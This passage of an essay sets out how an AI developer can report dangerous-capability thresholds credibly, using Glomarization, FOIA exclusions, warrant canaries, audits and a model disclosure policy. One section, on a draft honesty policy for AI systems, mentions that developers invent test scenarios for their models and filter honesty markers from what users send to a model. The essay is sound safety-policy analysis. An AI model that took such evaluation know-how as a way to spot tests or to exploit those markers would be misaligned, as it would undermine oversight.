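A leak changes what people believe, and no refusal can undo that, but the developer should give the same reply whether or not the leak is true. Lying is the worst option. In 2014 Talmon Marco, who ran the messaging company Viber, denied to Reuters that a sale was in the works, and within days the Japanese company Rakuten agreed to buy Viber for about $900 million. Primack (2014), in *What 'no comment' really means in M&A*, called Marco a liar and said reporters should be careful about trusting him in future. A developer caught lying would also lead readers to doubt every "not crossed" in its scheduled reports.

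A developer that wants to be able to answer serious leaks can decide in advance which publicly visible events will trigger an early report. For example, it might promise to bring forward its whole next report, covering all its models, if its share price moves by more than 15% in a day on news about a model's capabilities. The share price would then trigger the early report, whatever the answer was. The same promise could cover any demand from an exchange. But anyone who can start a convincing rumour could force a report, so the trigger should be hard to reach.

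Developers will also be tempted to publish good results early. Suppose a developer last reported no crossing, so readers put the chance of one since then at 10%. If the developer posts a reassuring update in half the quarters when it truthfully could, readers who see no update should raise their estimate to 18%. An executive's silence about a model also becomes evidence of a crossing if the executive tells interviewers only about the models that passed.

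Urgent warnings are harder to forbid, because a developer should not wait for its next report while people are in danger. But if it promises to warn the public whenever a model crosses the threshold, it has adopted the second rule, and its silence means that no model has crossed it. The exception should therefore apply only when people are in imminent danger, since a model can stay over the threshold for months in a well-guarded laboratory without putting anyone in such danger. In the meantime, the developer can tell the government and the people who can repair the flaws.

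A published report may also turn out to be wrong. The advice reported by LexisNexis distinguishes correcting a statement that was false from updating one that later events have made out of date, and developers can do the same. Suppose a developer's December report says that a model had not crossed the threshold by the end of August. If a better test in January shows that the August version had crossed it, the developer should correct the report within days. If the model crossed it in October, the developer should say so in the March report. The deadline for corrections has to be the same for false alarms and false reassurances. Otherwise, a company could release good news early by correcting false alarms within a week while taking a year to correct false reassurances.

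### One label for every redaction

Even a complete report can give away an answer through its redactions, if the developer redacts only alarming results. American law enforcement agencies have dealt with a similar problem. If a man who suspects that the FBI is investigating him asks for his own file, and the FBI says it is withholding records to protect an investigation, the reply confirms his suspicion. The FBI could neither confirm nor deny having records, but to avoid revealing anything it would have to give the same reply to everyone who asks for their own file, and hardly any of them are under secret investigation. In 1986 Congress therefore allowed agencies to treat three narrow kinds of record as if the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to them. An agency could then tell the man that it had no records responsive to his request, which would mislead him.

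The Department of Justice's *Implementing FOIA's Statutory Exclusion Provisions* describes a more honest method. Offices that keep criminal law enforcement records should put the same notice in every response, whether or not the requester is a suspect. The notice explains that the Act excludes certain records, that the response covers only the rest, and that readers should not take the notice as a sign that excluded records do or do not exist. Agencies should also consult a central office before using an exclusion, and must publish a yearly count. In fiscal year 2011 they used exclusions in fewer than 178 of 631,424 requests, or 0.03%.

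A developer could copy the notice by printing this sentence in every report: "We leave out details of this kind for every model, whatever the results." It would then have to leave the details out even when they were reassuring, and it should first ask California whether the state's redaction rule allows this.

The label on a withheld result should also avoid hinting at what the result is. *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible*, a forum post, describes a speaker who adds the same escape clause to every statement about their life. Asked whether they went to bed early, they might say, "Yes, or I don't want to tell you." The post warns against "Yes, or I did something I don't want to tell you about", because a friend who found out that the speaker had stayed up late could conclude that they had been doing something dubious. For the same reason, a developer should write "withheld under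 section 4 of our policy" rather than "withheld because the results are hazardous".

The yearly count is harder for an AI developer to copy. The Justice Department used exclusions in 147 of the 63,992 requests it processed that year, so nobody could tell from the count whether a particular request was among them. If a developer with three models reported that it had withheld one alarming result, readers would put the chance that it concerned any given model at one in three. A regulator could publish a safer count by combining figures from many developers.

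### Warrant canaries

Some organisations use the first rule in the table deliberately, because they want people to read their silence as an answer. A warrant canary, for example, is a regular statement that an organisation has not received a secret government demand for data. If a demand arrives with an order not to reveal it, the organisation stops publishing the statement, and readers infer that it has received one.

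According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, a company could argue that the American government can't make it repeat a statement that is no longer true. In most circumstances, the American constitution protects people from being forced to speak, and EFF knew of no case in which a court had upheld an order to say something false. No court had yet ruled on the company's argument.

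EFF and its partners tracked canaries for a year in a project called Canary Watch, which began with 11 and ended with almost 70. Some of the canaries were informative. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, had reported zero national security requests since July 2013, then changed its entry in 2015 to "0–249", which EFF thought strongly implied that it had received a request.

EFF could find no meaning in many other changes. Canaries came out days or weeks late, moved to new web addresses, or disappeared and came back unchanged. Almost every canary had its own format, which made automatic monitoring difficult, and there were many false alarms. Even occasional carelessness can make a missing canary weak evidence of a secret demand. Suppose 2% of organisations receive a secret demand and drop their canaries, while 6% of the others forget an update. Only about a quarter of the missing canaries would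 then result from a demand.

Even a warrant canary that works perfectly reveals very little. When Reddit dropped its canary in 2016, Schneier (2016) concluded in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* that the site had received a national security letter. But he could not tell whether the letter concerned one user or millions, or whether Reddit was fighting it.

A developer that regularly denies having a model over its top threshold has created a canary, intentionally or not. OpenAI's April 2025 framework contained such a denial. If OpenAI had dropped it from a later edition without explanation, attentive readers would have had reason to suspect that a model had crossed the threshold.

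Scheduled reports share one weakness with canaries, because readers can also take a late report as an answer. The developer can guard against this by using a standard form and filing the report early with an outside body, which publishes it on the set day. If the developer is unable to file, that body can at least tell readers that the report is missing and when it last received one.

### Getting people to believe the policy

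Listeners will discount even a well-designed policy if they doubt that the developer follows it. A listener might think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and be 90% sure that the developer keeps its promise always to refuse to answer. If the listener otherwise expects the developer to deny the capability whenever it truthfully can, a refusal should raise the estimate only to 22%. The less sure the listener is that the developer keeps its promise, the more a refusal should raise the estimate.

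*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes rules that could make some of a company's statements credible to its AI models. Developers routinely lie to their models during tests, for instance by inventing a scenario to see how a model will behave, so a model would have little reason to believe a sincere offer from its developer. Forethought calls the draft a rough research note based on a few days' thought. The draft does not cover statements to the public, but several of its methods would work for them.

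Under the draft, the company promises not to lie in any statement it places between a special pair of markers. It uses the markers rarely, and the policy explains that their absence is normally not evidence of deception. A developer could use its scheduled report the same way. It would make official statements about thresholds only in the report, and its policy would explain that the lack of a statement anywhere else means nothing.

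Forethought lets only designated administrators use the markers, and the company filters them out of what other people send to the model. A developer can't filter its employees' conversations, but it can limit who speaks for it about thresholds. The draft also names two exceptions: it allows false statements between the markers in the text a model first learns from, and in tests of models trained to expect them. Naming exceptions in advance matters because a company that discovers one later must either accept a bad outcome or break its promise.

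The company must also log every authorised use of the markers and every unauthorised use it knows of. A compliance officer reviews the log each quarter and publishes a report on whether the company followed the rules. The company encourages whistleblowers to report violations, promises not to retaliate against them, and agrees not to remove examples of its own violations from its models' training data. For a disclosure policy, this would mean recording slips. A spokesperson who had just denied a rumour could admit the slip on the spot and refuse to go further, as the *Glomarization FAQ* suggests, and the next report would list the denial as a breach.

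Forethought recommends that a real policy state how firmly the company is committed to each part and what it would take to change it. Otherwise a company may promise too much, go back on it, and damage the trust the policy was meant to create. Lukas Finnveden, whose proposal Forethought was developing, argued in *Being honest with AIs* for simple policies because it is easier to tell whether they apply. Simplicity would also help journalists, who can check whether a company gave the same reply about every model but not whether it weighed ten factors fairly each time.

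The draft's weak point here is that the company designates its own compliance officer. An outside auditor would be more convincing. The auditor would need the log of questions and replies, the dated test results, and the right to publish its finding without the company's approval. It would check that the company had refused to discuss models below the threshold as well as models above it, then report only whether the company had followed the policy. If the wording of the report varied with the test results, readers would try to infer the results from the wording. The auditor should also be free to disclose that the company had withheld evidence, a right that METR secured in its assessment of Anthropic.

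The developer could eventually let everyone check by publishing a cryptographic hash of its current answers each quarter, as Anthropic did with descriptions of unrepaired flaws, and the answers themselves two years later. The hashed document would also need to include a long random string, because otherwise anyone could hash the few possible answers and see which matched. Once the answers were public, a single refusal about a model that had been below the threshold would prove that the company did not always deny a crossing when it truthfully could.

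### Who checks a company that won't answer?

The main objection to refusing every question is that it protects companies from scrutiny. Couture discusses this problem in the case of market rumours in *Texas Gulf Sulphur*. In April 1964 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur played down rumours of a rich ore discovery in Ontario, then announced the discovery four days later. Couture concludes that lawyers today would probably tell such a company to stay silent, but she argues that silence is not the best response for society and that the pressures on companies should be changed to encourage them to answer.

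The objection is stronger for dangerous capabilities than for ore. An investor who sells too early loses money, while a hospital that doesn't know about a new kind of attack may lose the systems it uses to treat patients.

The usual reply is that a regulator can have the full answer while the public waits. Messinger and Critch offer a useful standard for this arrangement in *The onion test for integrity*. Under this test, each layer of what a person or organisation reveals may hide the layers beneath but must not mislead people about them. The statement "We answer this question in our quarterly report" passes the test. Anthropic's public summary of how much AI had sped up its research arguably fails it, because the summary left out some of the company's doubt about its estimate.

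Verified reports to a regulator address the risk that nobody outside the company knows what a model can do, but they don't let the public judge whether the regulator is doing its job. The regulator may have too few experts, or its government may want the capability for itself. This is a good argument against letting developers permanently refuse to publish, but a much weaker one against a three-month delay. An intelligence agency may need to protect a source for decades, while a developer mostly needs time for others to repair the flaws its model has found. Once the developer publishes, outsiders can see what the regulator knew and when, and can ask what it did in response.

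The delayed report is therefore the best of the five rules for a capability that defenders can do something about. If publishing the result would give nobody an advantage, the developer should publish at once. Permanent refusal is justified only for dangerous details, such as the design of a weapon, not for the fact that a model has crossed a threshold.

### A model policy

A developer could adopt the following policy before it begins testing its next model. The dates and figures are examples.

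1. *On the first day of March, June, September and December, we report on our most capable models, released or not, as they stood three months earlier. For each dangerous capability we write "crossed", "not crossed", "inconclusive" or "not tested", with the date by which we must finish any missing test. When we release a model, we publish its results the same day.* Readers never have to interpret a gap, and defenders get time to prepare. A release ends the delay because people outside the company can then use the model.

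2. *Between reports, we do not say whether an unreleased model has crossed a threshold. We also refuse questions whose answers could reveal this, such as whether safety concerns have delayed a launch. We give the same reply about every model and do not deny false rumours.* Each denial would make the next refusal look like a "yes".

3. *A spokesperson who has not seen the results decides which questions this covers.* The decision then can't depend on the answer.

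4. *We leave the same kinds of detail out of every report and mark each gap with the same words.* A label that appeared only beside bad results would identify them.

5. *We publish early only if our share price moves by more than 15% in a day on news about a model's capabilities, or if the law or a stock exchange requires an answer. We then bring forward the whole report. We warn the public at once if people are in imminent danger.* Outsiders can see most of these triggers, and reporting on every model stops the company from releasing only its good news.

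6. *We correct errors within seven days of finding them, whichever way they point. Changes since the report date wait for the next report.* Readers can rely on what the company has published without expecting a running commentary.

7. *We give our full results to the regulator as soon as we have them, and details of software flaws to the people who can repair them.* Someone with the power to act knows the answer while the public waits.

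8. *An outside auditor reads our results and our log of questions and replies, and publishes a finding each quarter on whether we followed this policy. Employees may report breaches to the auditor, and we will not retaliate against them.* A refusal is neutral only to people who believe that the company would have refused in any case.

9. *Changes to this policy take effect six months after we announce them, and earlier versions stay public.* Otherwise the company could switch from answering to refusing in the week it got an alarming result, and readers would be right to treat the switch as an answer.
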